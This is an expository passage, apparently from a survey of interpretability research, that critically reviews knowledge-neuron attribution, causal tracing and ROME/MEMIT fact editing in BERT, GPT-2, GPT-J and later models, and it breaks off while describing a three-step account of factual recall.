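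Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and the probability of "Dublin" is 0.50 at activation 0, 0.62 at 1 and 0.64 at 2. The gradient at 2 is small because the curve has almost flattened, so that gradient alone would make the neuron seem unimportant. Integrating the gradient from 0 to 2 gives 0.14, the total increase in probability.

Integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. The score, as defined, is therefore $P(\bar a_n) - P(0)$, the amount the probability would fall if someone zeroed only that neuron.

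### From high scores to knowledge neurons

A neuron might score highly on one sentence because it handles that sentence's syntax. Dai and colleagues assumed that different wordings of a fact share the neurons that express the fact but not the neurons that handle wording. They took 27,738 facts from ParaRel, a dataset with several wordings for each relation. For each wording, they selected the neurons that scored above 20% of the highest score, then kept only those selected for more than 70% of the fact's wordings.

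The researchers started with the 70% cutoff, then adjusted it for each relation in steps of five percentage points until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The final average of 4.13 mostly reflects this tuning, since they would have changed the cutoff if the average had been 20.

Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers. For comparison, the researchers ran the same selection with each neuron's activation as its score:

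| | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the right answer's probability when zeroed | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change when doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The same neurons were often the most active across different facts, and they had almost no effect on the answer. Strong activity is therefore a poor indicator of a neuron's influence on the answer. This is also a problem for studies that interpret neurons from the texts that activate them most.

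The percentages in the last two rows are relative changes. A 29% drop lowers a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, so the right answer may still be the most likely one.

Zeroing the neurons is also not an independent test, because the attribution score already measures the effect of zeroing each one. Zeroing a group of high-scoring neurons should therefore lower the probability. Doubling the activations is a somewhat better test because it goes beyond the range that the score covers.

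In a better experiment, Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web that contained both the subject and the answer, and blanked out the answer. The knowledge neurons' average activation was 0.485 on these sentences, and 0.019 on sentences that contained only the subject and had a random word blanked out. This difference could come from neurons that promote an answer such as "Dublin" whatever the sentence says about it, but the examples suggest that what the sentence says matters. The two neurons for Ireland's capital averaged 5.77 on a sentence that called Dublin the capital of Ireland, and only 1.27 on one that called it Ireland's most iconic destination. They may still respond to talk of capitals in general, since facts with the same relation share some of their neurons.

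### Editing facts through their neurons

The researchers next tried to change BERT's answers. For ten facts per relation, they edited the knowledge neurons' memory values by subtracting the old answer's embedding and adding eight times the new answer's. BERT stopped giving the old answer in 48.5% of cases and gave the intended new one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

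Random neurons are a weak control because many are probably close to inactive on a given prompt, and editing an inactive neuron barely changes the output. A fairer control would have edited the most active neurons, as in the zeroing test. As with the edits to the Neural Knowledge Bank, an edit can also succeed even if the neuron didn't hold the old fact.

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the memory values of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among a relation's facts. For places of birth, the edit raised perplexity from 1,450 to 2,996 on that relation and by 1.1% on other relations. For citizenship, the increase was smaller, from 28.0 to 38.3. The erasure was fairly selective, but a perplexity of 1,450 means BERT was already poor at naming birthplaces before the edit.

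All the answers in these experiments were single words. The researchers called the work preliminary and left open whether a model can use such knowledge for anything beyond filling in blanks.

### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the procedure to grammatical agreement. Agreement isn't a fact, so if the procedure finds neurons that store facts, we might expect it to behave differently here. They used BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is correct and the other contains a single error, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses".

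When the word before the noun was blanked out, the search in BERT returned one neuron for plurals and one for singulars. It returned the plural neuron for every noun combined with "these" or "those" and for none combined with "this" or "that". It returned the singular neuron for most nouns combined with "this" or "that" and never for the plural forms. Zeroing the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not used. It also made most singular words more likely.

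Niu and colleagues found that in BERT these grammar neurons lay in the same top layers as the fact neurons and were concentrated to a similar degree. They concluded that one mechanism may handle both grammar and facts, and argued that it stores "token expression patterns", or patterns of which words appear together, rather than knowledge.

Part of their evidence comes from the word "scattered". Grammar allows it with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but English speakers use it more often with plurals. Zeroing the plural neuron made "scattered" significantly less likely, so the neuron doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly. It may track which words occur near plurals, or it may represent the idea of more than one thing.

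Their other main argument is that the neurons rarely determine the outcome. Editing the number neurons lowered BERT's accuracy on these pairs from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop among the four agreement tests they reported. For facts, they cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which editing through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. These results are evidence against the idea that BERT stores a piece of information only in a handful of neurons. They don't show that those neurons hold none of it, because other neurons could hold copies.

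Niu and colleagues also proposed that an edit to real knowledge should carry over to equivalent statements. They tested this with ROME, a later method that rewrites feed-forward weights. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

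The toothache example is the more damaging of the two, because an edit about Canada leaves Italy's capital unchanged, so "Italy" remains a true completion even if the edit worked. But in both cases, a failed edit may reflect a crude editing method rather than a lack of knowledge in the original weights.

### Why another study found grammar dispersed

*Finding patterns in Knowledge Attribution for Transformers* (Juneja and Agarwal, 2022) had already compared grammar with facts and reached the opposite conclusion. It used the same kind of attribution on a multilingual version of BERT.

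The researchers compared the neurons for two facts, that Paris is the capital of France and that Berlin is the capital of Germany. The neurons shared by both facts were mostly in layers 7–10, with fewer in the layers above. The researchers suggested that the middle layers identify the relation, here "capital of", and the last layers supply the city. Prompts in French and English shared about as many neurons as two sets of English prompts, so these neurons do not seem to depend on the wording of one language.

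To test grammar, Juneja and Agarwal had BERT choose the verb form that agreed with a sentence's subject. Most of the sentences were nonsense, so that the meanings of the words would give no clue. The highest scores were about a third as high as those for facts. (The text gives about 0.1 and 0.3, while the charts show values about ten times smaller, but the ratio is similar.) They inferred that grammatical knowledge is probably spread more widely among the neurons.

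| | Niu and colleagues | Juneja and Agarwal |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, GPT-2, LLaMA-2 7B | Multilingual BERT |
| Grammar tested | Agreement of determiners, verbs and pronouns | Agreement of verbs |
| Sentences | BLiMP pairs | Mostly nonsense |
| Sign of concentration | Same neurons score highly on many prompts | Height of the highest score |
| Facts for comparison | Relations from ParaRel | Capitals of France and Germany |

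The two results can both be true because they measure different things. A neuron can have the top score on every sentence even if that score is low each time. Dai and colleagues' procedure doesn't show whether the top score is high or low, because it compares each neuron only with the highest score on the same prompt. Niu and colleagues also adjusted the cutoff to get two to five neurons, so the search favoured a small set whether or not the rest of the network contributed.

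However, a low peak is weak evidence that grammar is spread across many neurons. The peak's height depends on how much probability the model gives the answer, and a nonsense sentence provides little basis for predicting any particular verb, so there is less to attribute to any neuron. A fair comparison of facts and grammar would measure what share of the total effect the top neurons account for, or how many neurons must be removed before the model starts to fail.

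The number of neurons found also depends on which word is blanked out. In the test that produced the two number neurons, the answer was always one of four words. When Niu and colleagues blanked out the noun instead, as in "Craig explored that grocery ___", the search in BERT returned more than two dozen neurons for each grammatical number. A few neurons may be enough to shift the odds between "that" and "those", while the choice between "store" and "stores" could depend on neurons tied to particular nouns.

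The result also depends on the model. Niu and colleagues measured how similar attribution scores were across prompts, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical patterns). In BERT, similarity for determiner-noun agreement was 0.55–0.67, well within the range for facts (0.21–0.87). In GPT-2 it was 0.15–0.24, below every fact relation (0.27–0.76). Their main claim that grammar is as concentrated as facts therefore holds for their BERT results but not for GPT-2, where their figures look more like those of Juneja and Agarwal.

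### Different wordings, different neurons

The original selection depends on the assumption that rewordings of a fact share neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (*Knowledge Localization*, 2024) tested that assumption on GPT-2 and two larger Meta models, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they found the neurons for each wording separately and computed the share that appeared for more than one wording. They classed a fact as inconsistent if this share fell below a fixed threshold.

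By all three attribution methods tested, 42% of facts were inconsistent in GPT-2, 55% in LLaMA2-7b and 77% in LLaMA3-8b. Even for the consistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, different wordings shared an average of only 16–19% of their neurons.

The researchers then zeroed the weights of the neurons for one wording and tested the other wordings. In LLaMA3-8b, the erasure carried over to other wordings with a score of 0.30 for consistent facts but only 0.04 for inconsistent ones. Zeroing the neurons for all wordings together raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text.

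Chen and colleagues concluded that many neurons are tied to a question's wording rather than to a fact, and that attention helps select the right ones for each question. Errors in the attribution could also make the neurons for different wordings look less alike than they are. Agreement among the three methods makes this less likely, but similar methods could share the same errors. Under either explanation, the finding of about four neurons per fact in BERT doesn't carry over well to these newer models.

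### The same neurons for different facts

Knowledge neurons should also differ between unrelated facts. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) repeated the attribution in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 model, using 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Eight neurons each ranked among the 20 highest-scoring on 16 to 19 of the prompts. He argues that such neurons in this layer adjust predictions in general, for example by promoting common words such as "the" and "in", and that the facts reach the layer through the residual stream.

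Niu and colleagues' lists for the same model support his point. Three of the eight neurons (1611, 2044 and 2910) are among the five they found for masculine pronouns such as "himself", and a fourth (2173) is among the five for singular verbs. A neuron that scores highly for capitals, chemical symbols and "himself" is unlikely to store any one of them.

Balogh also found that zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average. This seems to contradict the definition of the score, since zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. Either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. The experiment used only 20 prompts and one layer of a small model, so it doesn't establish what the neurons in BERT do.

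### Specialisation across many neurons

Even if individual neurons don't each store a single fact, some feed-forward neurons may matter more for one topic than for others. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models*, measured this in 20 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. They chose 525 Wikipedia topics, including people, places and events, and had GPT-4o write ten multiple-choice questions on each.

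For a given topic, they averaged each neuron's activation over the ten questions and compared this with its average over 50 questions on five other topics. They ranked the neurons in each layer by the absolute size of the difference, so a neuron counts whether its activation rises or falls. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons in every layer except the first five, which handle basic text processing, and asked all the questions again. The specialisation score compares the damage:

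$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{|G_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{after}}|}{G_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $C$ is the accuracy on the topic's questions and $G$ is the accuracy on the others. Suppose a model starts at 80% accuracy and, after some neurons are zeroed, gets 50% of the topic's questions and 66% of the others right. Its score is $(0.66 - 0.50)/0.80 = 0.20$. The researchers calculated this score with 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the neurons zeroed and averaged the five results.

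These groups are far larger than the four neurons of Dai and colleagues. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, even the smallest setting removes 1,000.

Models that answered more questions correctly had higher specialisation scores, with a correlation of 0.92 across the 20 models. In the Qwen1.5 family, the score rose from 0.019 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.184 at 14 billion. Popular topics, which appear more often in training text, also had higher scores than obscure ones.

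Some of this correlation may come from the measure itself. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model that starts near that level can't lose much accuracy on any topic or show a large gap. The researchers also used the same questions to choose the neurons and to measure the damage, so some of the neurons may respond to the wording of those questions rather than to the topic.

Across ten training checkpoints of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy rose noticeably between steps 310,000 and 510,000, while the specialisation score stayed below 0.1. Specialisation became clear only from step 610,000, when accuracy rose further. The model therefore seems to have learned many of the answers before its neurons became very specialised.

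To test whether specialisation causes better performance, Hong and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B further on web pages about ten popular topics. In each run, they updated one set of feed-forward memory values and froze everything else. They compared four sets: all the values, only those of the neurons most active for the topics, all except those of the most active neurons, and a random set as large as the active one.

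| Memory values trained | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-7B specialisation | Qwen2-7B accuracy | Qwen2-7B specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.124 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.110 |
| Most active for the topics | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.133 |
| All except the most active | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.114 |
| Random set | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.122 |

Training the most active neurons gave the best accuracy and the highest specialisation in both models, and two indirect measures of hallucination also improved. Hong and colleagues took this to confirm a causal link. But with ten questions on each of ten topics, a gain from 0.60 to 0.67 is only about seven more correct answers, and the reported margins on the accuracies range from ±0.1 to ±0.3. The two models' specialisation scores also don't seem to be on the same scale.

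Even if the gains are real, the experiment varied which weights were trained, and specialisation changed only as a side effect, so training the active neurons may have raised accuracy and specialisation separately. Training them should beat training a random set because the gradient for a neuron's memory value is proportional to the neuron's activation, so neurons that are nearly inactive on a topic change little when trained on text about it. This can't explain why training the active neurons also beat training all the neurons, since the full set includes the active ones. Restricting the training may have reduced interference with other knowledge, as the researchers suggest, but with margins of error this wide the difference could also be noise.

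## Tracing a fact to the feed-forward weights and rewriting it there

Researchers can look for the word and layers at which a model retrieves a fact, instead of searching for the few neurons behind it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts to the middle feed-forward layers as these process the last token of the subject's name. They then changed single facts by rewriting one feed-forward matrix. Later researchers reproduced both results but found almost no connection between the tracing results and the success of the edits, which weakens the claim that the fact was stored in the rewritten matrix.

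### Three runs of one prompt

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, splits the name into "Space", "Need" and "le", so the subject's last token is "le". Causal tracing runs the model on this prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter records every internal state. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
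2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the experimenter puts back the state from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual.

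The two probabilities come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, who later repeated the method on GPT-J.

Write $P$ for the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ for the corrupted run, and $P_{*}^{(i,l)}$ for the run that restores the state at token $i$ and layer $l$. The total effect and the indirect effect are then

$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_* \qquad \mathrm{IE}(i,l) = P_{*}^{(i,l)} - P_*$$

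The total effect for the Space Needle is 0.922. If restoring the state at "le" in some layer raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.401, that state would have an indirect effect of 0.400.

A large indirect effect means that the restored state contains enough information about the subject for the rest of the model to produce the answer, but it may not contain the answer itself. For example, a state in a low layer may only identify the building, while the weights that link the building to Seattle are in later layers.

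### Averages over 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, completed correctly. They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and repeated each trace with ten different draws of noise. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a drop they report as an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

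States in two places had large indirect effects. One was the prompt's last token in the top layers, which is no surprise because the model produces its answer there. The other was the subject's last token in the middle layers. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. (The appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would make it 6.5 points.)

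The researchers then restored only the outputs of feed-forward layers or only those of attention layers:

| What they restored | Token | Average indirect effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One state of the residual stream, layer 15 | Subject's last | 8.7 |
| Ten feed-forward outputs, centred on layer 17 | Subject's last | 6.6 |
| Ten attention outputs | Subject's last | 1.6 |
| Ten attention outputs, centred on layer 32 | Prompt's last | about 8.0 |

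The figures for feed-forward and attention outputs come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once. Restoring one layer's output generally had a negligible effect, so the 6.6 points measure the effect of about ten layers, not of layer 17 alone. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that such windows may also inflate the result, because restoring several layers together can keep corrupted information from flowing through the window, which restoring one layer can't do.

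Another experiment gives better evidence for the feed-forward layers. Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject's last token while holding every feed-forward output at that token to its corrupted value. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, but states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this pattern. An early state therefore helps only if the feed-forward layers above it can process it. Those layers may supply "Seattle", or they may only combine "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of one building, from which other components get the city.

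Meng and colleagues favoured the first reading. They proposed that each middle feed-forward layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of it to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers would then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

### How stable the traces are

Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" and the last word hardly mattered. In GPT-J, Hase and colleagues found many facts whose traces peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the average peak. The peaks also moved towards the first and last layers with a smaller window, mainly because a wide window gets cut off at the ends of the stack.

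The wording of the prompt also affects which layer tracing points to. When *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the peak was at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, but they did not identify one layer as the location of the fact.

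The noise is another weak point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can recover the right answer despite the corruption, which leaves little to trace. Meng and colleagues had the same problem in their own tests with weaker noise. But strong noise gives the model embeddings unlike any it received in training. Meng and colleagues did get similar traces with noise drawn from other distributions, so the general pattern doesn't depend on one noise distribution.

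### Deriving the rank-one edit

To test whether the middle layers store facts, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes only the output matrix of one feed-forward layer. Niu and colleagues later tried the method on examples about toothaches and capitals.

ROME treats that matrix as a linear memory. Let $k$ be the vector of the layer's activations, with one number per neuron, and let $W$ be the output matrix, so that the layer's output is $v = kW$. Meng and colleagues call $k$ a key and $v$ a value. A fact's key is a pattern across all the neurons, whereas Geva interprets each neuron separately.

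Suppose the layer already stores many pairs. Stack their keys as the rows of a matrix $K$ and their values as the rows of $V$. The matrix that fits these pairs with the smallest squared error satisfies

$$K^{\top}K\,W = K^{\top}V$$

Now add a new pair, $k_*$ for the Space Needle and $v_*$ for being in Paris. The new matrix $\hat W$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible but must give exactly $k_*\hat W = v_*$. With a row vector $\lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers for this constraint, the condition becomes

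$$K^{\top}K\,\hat W = K^{\top}V + k_*^{\top}\lambda$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $K^{\top}K$, gives $C(\hat W - W) = k_*^{\top}\lambda$. The update is therefore

$$\hat W = W + C^{-1}k_*^{\top}\lambda \qquad \lambda = \frac{v_* - k_*W}{k_*\,C^{-1}k_*^{\top}}$$

The formula for $\lambda$ follows from requiring the updated matrix to map $k_*$ to $v_*$. Its numerator is the difference between $v_*$ and the old matrix's output for $k_*$. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It moves every neuron's memory value along the same direction, $\lambda$, by an amount that varies from neuron to neuron.

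Nobody knows which pairs a real layer stores, so the researchers estimated $C$ from 100,000 activation vectors that GPT-2 XL produced on Wikipedia text. Including $C$ in the update limits side effects. Suppose a layer has two neurons and $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so neuron 1 is much more active on ordinary text. The activations for the Space Needle are (2, 1), and the output has to change by (4, −2). Then $C^{-1}k_*^{\top}$ has entries 0.5 and 1, the denominator is 2, and $\lambda$ is (2, −1). Memory value 1 changes by (1, −0.5) and memory value 2 by (2, −1), which together give the required $2 \cdot (1, -0.5) + 1 \cdot (2, -1) = (4, -2)$. Memory value 2 changes more, even though the Space Needle activates neuron 2 less, because changing it has less effect on the layer's output for other text.

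The derivation assumes that training has left $W$ at the least-squares optimum, which is at best roughly true. But the formula stores the new pair exactly, with $k_*\hat W = v_*$, for any starting matrix, including a random one.

### Choosing the key and the value

ROME computes the key by running the model on several short texts that end in the subject's name and averaging the activations at the last token. Varying the openings makes the key depend less on what comes before the name.

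The value comes from an optimization. ROME freezes all the weights and replaces the layer's output at the subject's last token with a free vector $z$. Gradient descent then adjusts $z$ to minimize

$$-\log P_z(\text{Paris} \mid \text{prompt}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid \text{“Space Needle is a”}) \,\big\|\, P(\cdot \mid \text{“Space Needle is a”})\big)$$

averaged over the same kind of varied openings. The first term rewards vectors that make the model answer "Paris". The second penalizes any change in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle stays a tower. The optimized vector becomes $v_*$, and the update formula writes it into $W$. For GPT-2 XL, the researchers edited layer 18, near the centre of the feed-forward effect, and an edit took about two seconds.

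### Results on CounterFact

Earlier tests of editing often used facts to which the model already assigned a high probability. Meng and colleagues built a harder dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 false statements to insert, such as that Gazi University is headquartered in Glasgow instead of Ankara. Each record also has two paraphrases of the prompt and up to ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, which in this example are other organizations based in Ankara.

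There are three main scores. Efficacy is the share of cases in which the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. Generalisation is the same share on the paraphrases. Specificity is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the true answer is still more probable than the inserted one. On 7,500 records with GPT-2 XL, the percentages were:

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
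|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a cap on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures, and on GPT-J it scored 99.9, 99.1 and 78.9. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but the edit did not change the physicist Robert Millikan's field. Editing knowledge neurons barely improved on no edit at all, though the researchers used a reimplementation of that method with its default settings.

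The score only compares two answers, so an edit can succeed even if neither is the model's first choice. With ROME, though, the new answer was more probable than the old one by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompts and 62.7 on the paraphrases.

Generalisation has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. The paraphrases always keep the subject's exact name, and that name produces the key. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that answer would need a second edit.

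They also tried ROME at every combination of layer and token. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best around layer 18, close to where the average traces peaked. They took this as confirmation that the middle feed-forward layers store the facts. For comparison, they fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of attention layer 33 to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model repeated the new fact on the original prompt but still called the Eiffel Tower a symbol of France when asked what it is. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attention edit used a different and cruder method.

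### Tracing strength and edit success

If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with strong traces at that layer. Meng and colleagues had compared only averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested the prediction on individual facts, using 652 from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly.

For each fact they measured the tracing effect at each layer, using windows of five feed-forward layers, and the success of a ROME edit at nine of GPT-J's layers. Their measure of success was the rewrite score, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved:

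$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the new answer from 0.20 to 0.60 scores 0.5.

At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. At most layers it was close to zero. A regression on layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

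There may have been little variation left for tracing to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most edits at those layers succeeded, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failures at the last layer. Layer choice explained less of the variation on other measures, but tracing still added little. On paraphrases, layer choice explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, and tracing added 2.4 points. With constrained fine-tuning of one layer, layer choice explained 75.6% of the variation in rewrite scores, and tracing added 0.2 points.

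Facts might also be spread across every layer, so Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added 0.2 points for these facts.

They also changed the goal of the edit, in case inserting a falsehood was the wrong test. The table shows the most that tracing added to the explained variation with any of four editing methods, for the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in":

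| Edit | Goal | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

Erasure is the most informative case, because removing a fact should depend on finding it. Fact forcing did best, but it closely resembles causal tracing, using the same noisy input and the same target. Even for fact forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using the traces to choose a layer.

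### Why a successful edit does not prove storage

Like the edits to knowledge neurons, a ROME edit can succeed even if the edited weights never held the old fact. ROME searches for an output at the chosen layer that makes the model predict "Paris", and a large enough addition to the residual stream at one layer can outweigh the contributions of the others. Suppose layers 14–18 together raise the score of "Seattle" by 6. If an edit at layer 6 raises the score of "Paris" by 10, the model will still predict "Paris", although layer 6 never held the original fact. Hase and colleagues summarize this explanation as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They left it as a hypothesis and found it surprising, since swapping a transformer's layers usually damages the model badly.

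*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from the geometry of activations. The researchers searched a feed-forward layer's activations for a single direction that controls the answer. They found directions along which copying a value from another run made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But the effect disappeared when they copied the layer's whole activation vector, which should have carried over at least as much information, and when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence later computation. The directions were therefore artefacts of the search. For a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers, a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one such direction. The researchers expect rank-one edits to exist in these layers whether or not the layers recall the fact.

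A successful edit could still help show where a fact is stored if edits elsewhere failed. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tested this for model behaviour more generally. Wang and Veitch adapted alignment training to find the best edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. They concluded that a successful local edit provides "little to no evidence" that the location encodes the behaviour.

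By this standard, Meng and colleagues' comparison of edits across layers and tokens is better evidence than any single successful edit, because it includes places where edits worked less well. It supports the importance of the subject's last token, but it is weaker evidence for the importance of particular layers, because ROME works well at nearly all of them.

### Where recall happens and where to intervene

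According to Hase and colleagues, causal tracing shows where a model's internal states carry information about a fact, while an editing experiment shows where changing the weights has the desired effect. These places can differ, so a poor correlation between tracing results and edit success is not evidence that causal tracing is wrong.

This defence weakens the original argument. If the two methods answer different questions, ROME's success can't confirm what the traces suggest. The case for storage then has to rest on tracing and on the experiment that held feed-forward outputs fixed. Both show that the middle feed-forward layers matter for recall at the subject's last token but, like other interventions on activations, they don't show that the answer is stored there.

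*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with edit success across the layers of two models that fill in blanked-out tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well in layers beyond those with strong traces. Two other localization methods agreed with causal tracing in both models, so faulty tracing probably doesn't explain Dream's low correlation. The LLaDA result is compatible with that of Hase and colleagues, because a layer can have strong traces and be good for editing on average even if the traces of a particular fact don't show where to edit that fact. Researchers still use averaged traces to choose which layers to edit, as *Moir* (2026) did for Llama-3.1-8B.

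### Using edits to find the features behind a fact

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited a fact in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, and then looked for what had changed inside the model. This reversed the usual order of locating a fact before editing it.

Friedman and Song described the model's computation with an attribution graph. To build one, researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers. It does this with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The graph's nodes include the features active on a prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Friedman and Song used an existing transcoder with 426,000 features. They edited the model with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads the change over several layers, in this case layers 3–10.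 They built one graph before the edit and one after, using the same transcoder, and compared them.

After an edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, the features that disappeared were mostly at the end of the prompt in layers 15–25. The highest-ranked one responds to phrases such as "Grand Palais at Paris", and another responds to the French Revolution. The features that appeared included one for "in Rome, Italy", one that promotes "Caesar" and "legion", and one that responds to Romulus and Remus. The edit therefore changed features for things associated with the two cities as well as for their names.

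Many of the new features were at the subject's last token in layers 7–10. MEMIT had written its change into those layers, so this isn't evidence that the model normally stores locations there. One feature from layer 7 ranked among the top features in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated facts, and Friedman and Song suspect that it reflects the editing itself.

The raw comparison also counts far too many features as changed. Across 500 edits, newly appeared features made up 94.4% of the graph after the edit, and disappeared features made up 27.2% of the graph before it. The researchers discarded every feature that changed no more than features typically do on prompts about neighbouring, unedited facts, which reduced these shares to 14.0% and 3.2%. Some of the remaining changes may come from the transcoder, which was trained on the unedited model and imitates the edited one less well. On a scale from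 0 to 1, the score for how much of the computation the transcoder's features capture fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but hardly changed on neighbouring prompts.

Friedman and Song tested the features' causal effects by changing their activations in the unedited model for 24 facts. As a baseline, they took the same number of features with the most influence on the answer in the same graph, without comparing graphs. Before any features were discarded, amplifying the top 5% of those that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, against 5.90 for the baseline. Suppressing the top 5% of those that had disappeared lowered the old answer's score by 42.4, against 41.3 for the baseline. After the discarding step, suppression lowered the old answer's score by only 24.8, against 35.3 for the baseline. Comparing graphs therefore helped to find features that produce the inserted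 answer, but for the original fact it did no better than ranking features from the unedited model alone.

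## What attention contributes to recalling facts

Causal tracing also showed strong effects in attention layers at the prompt's last token. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that these layers copy a fact that feed-forward layers have already supplied. Later experiments are consistent with this for many facts, but some suggest that attention layers also store facts or do much of the early processing of the subject.

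### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and divided recall into three steps. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", they would run as follows:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many properties of the Space Needle to the residual stream at "le", the subject's last token, whether or not the prompt asks for them.
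2. Information about the relation, "is in the city of", reaches the prompt's last token.
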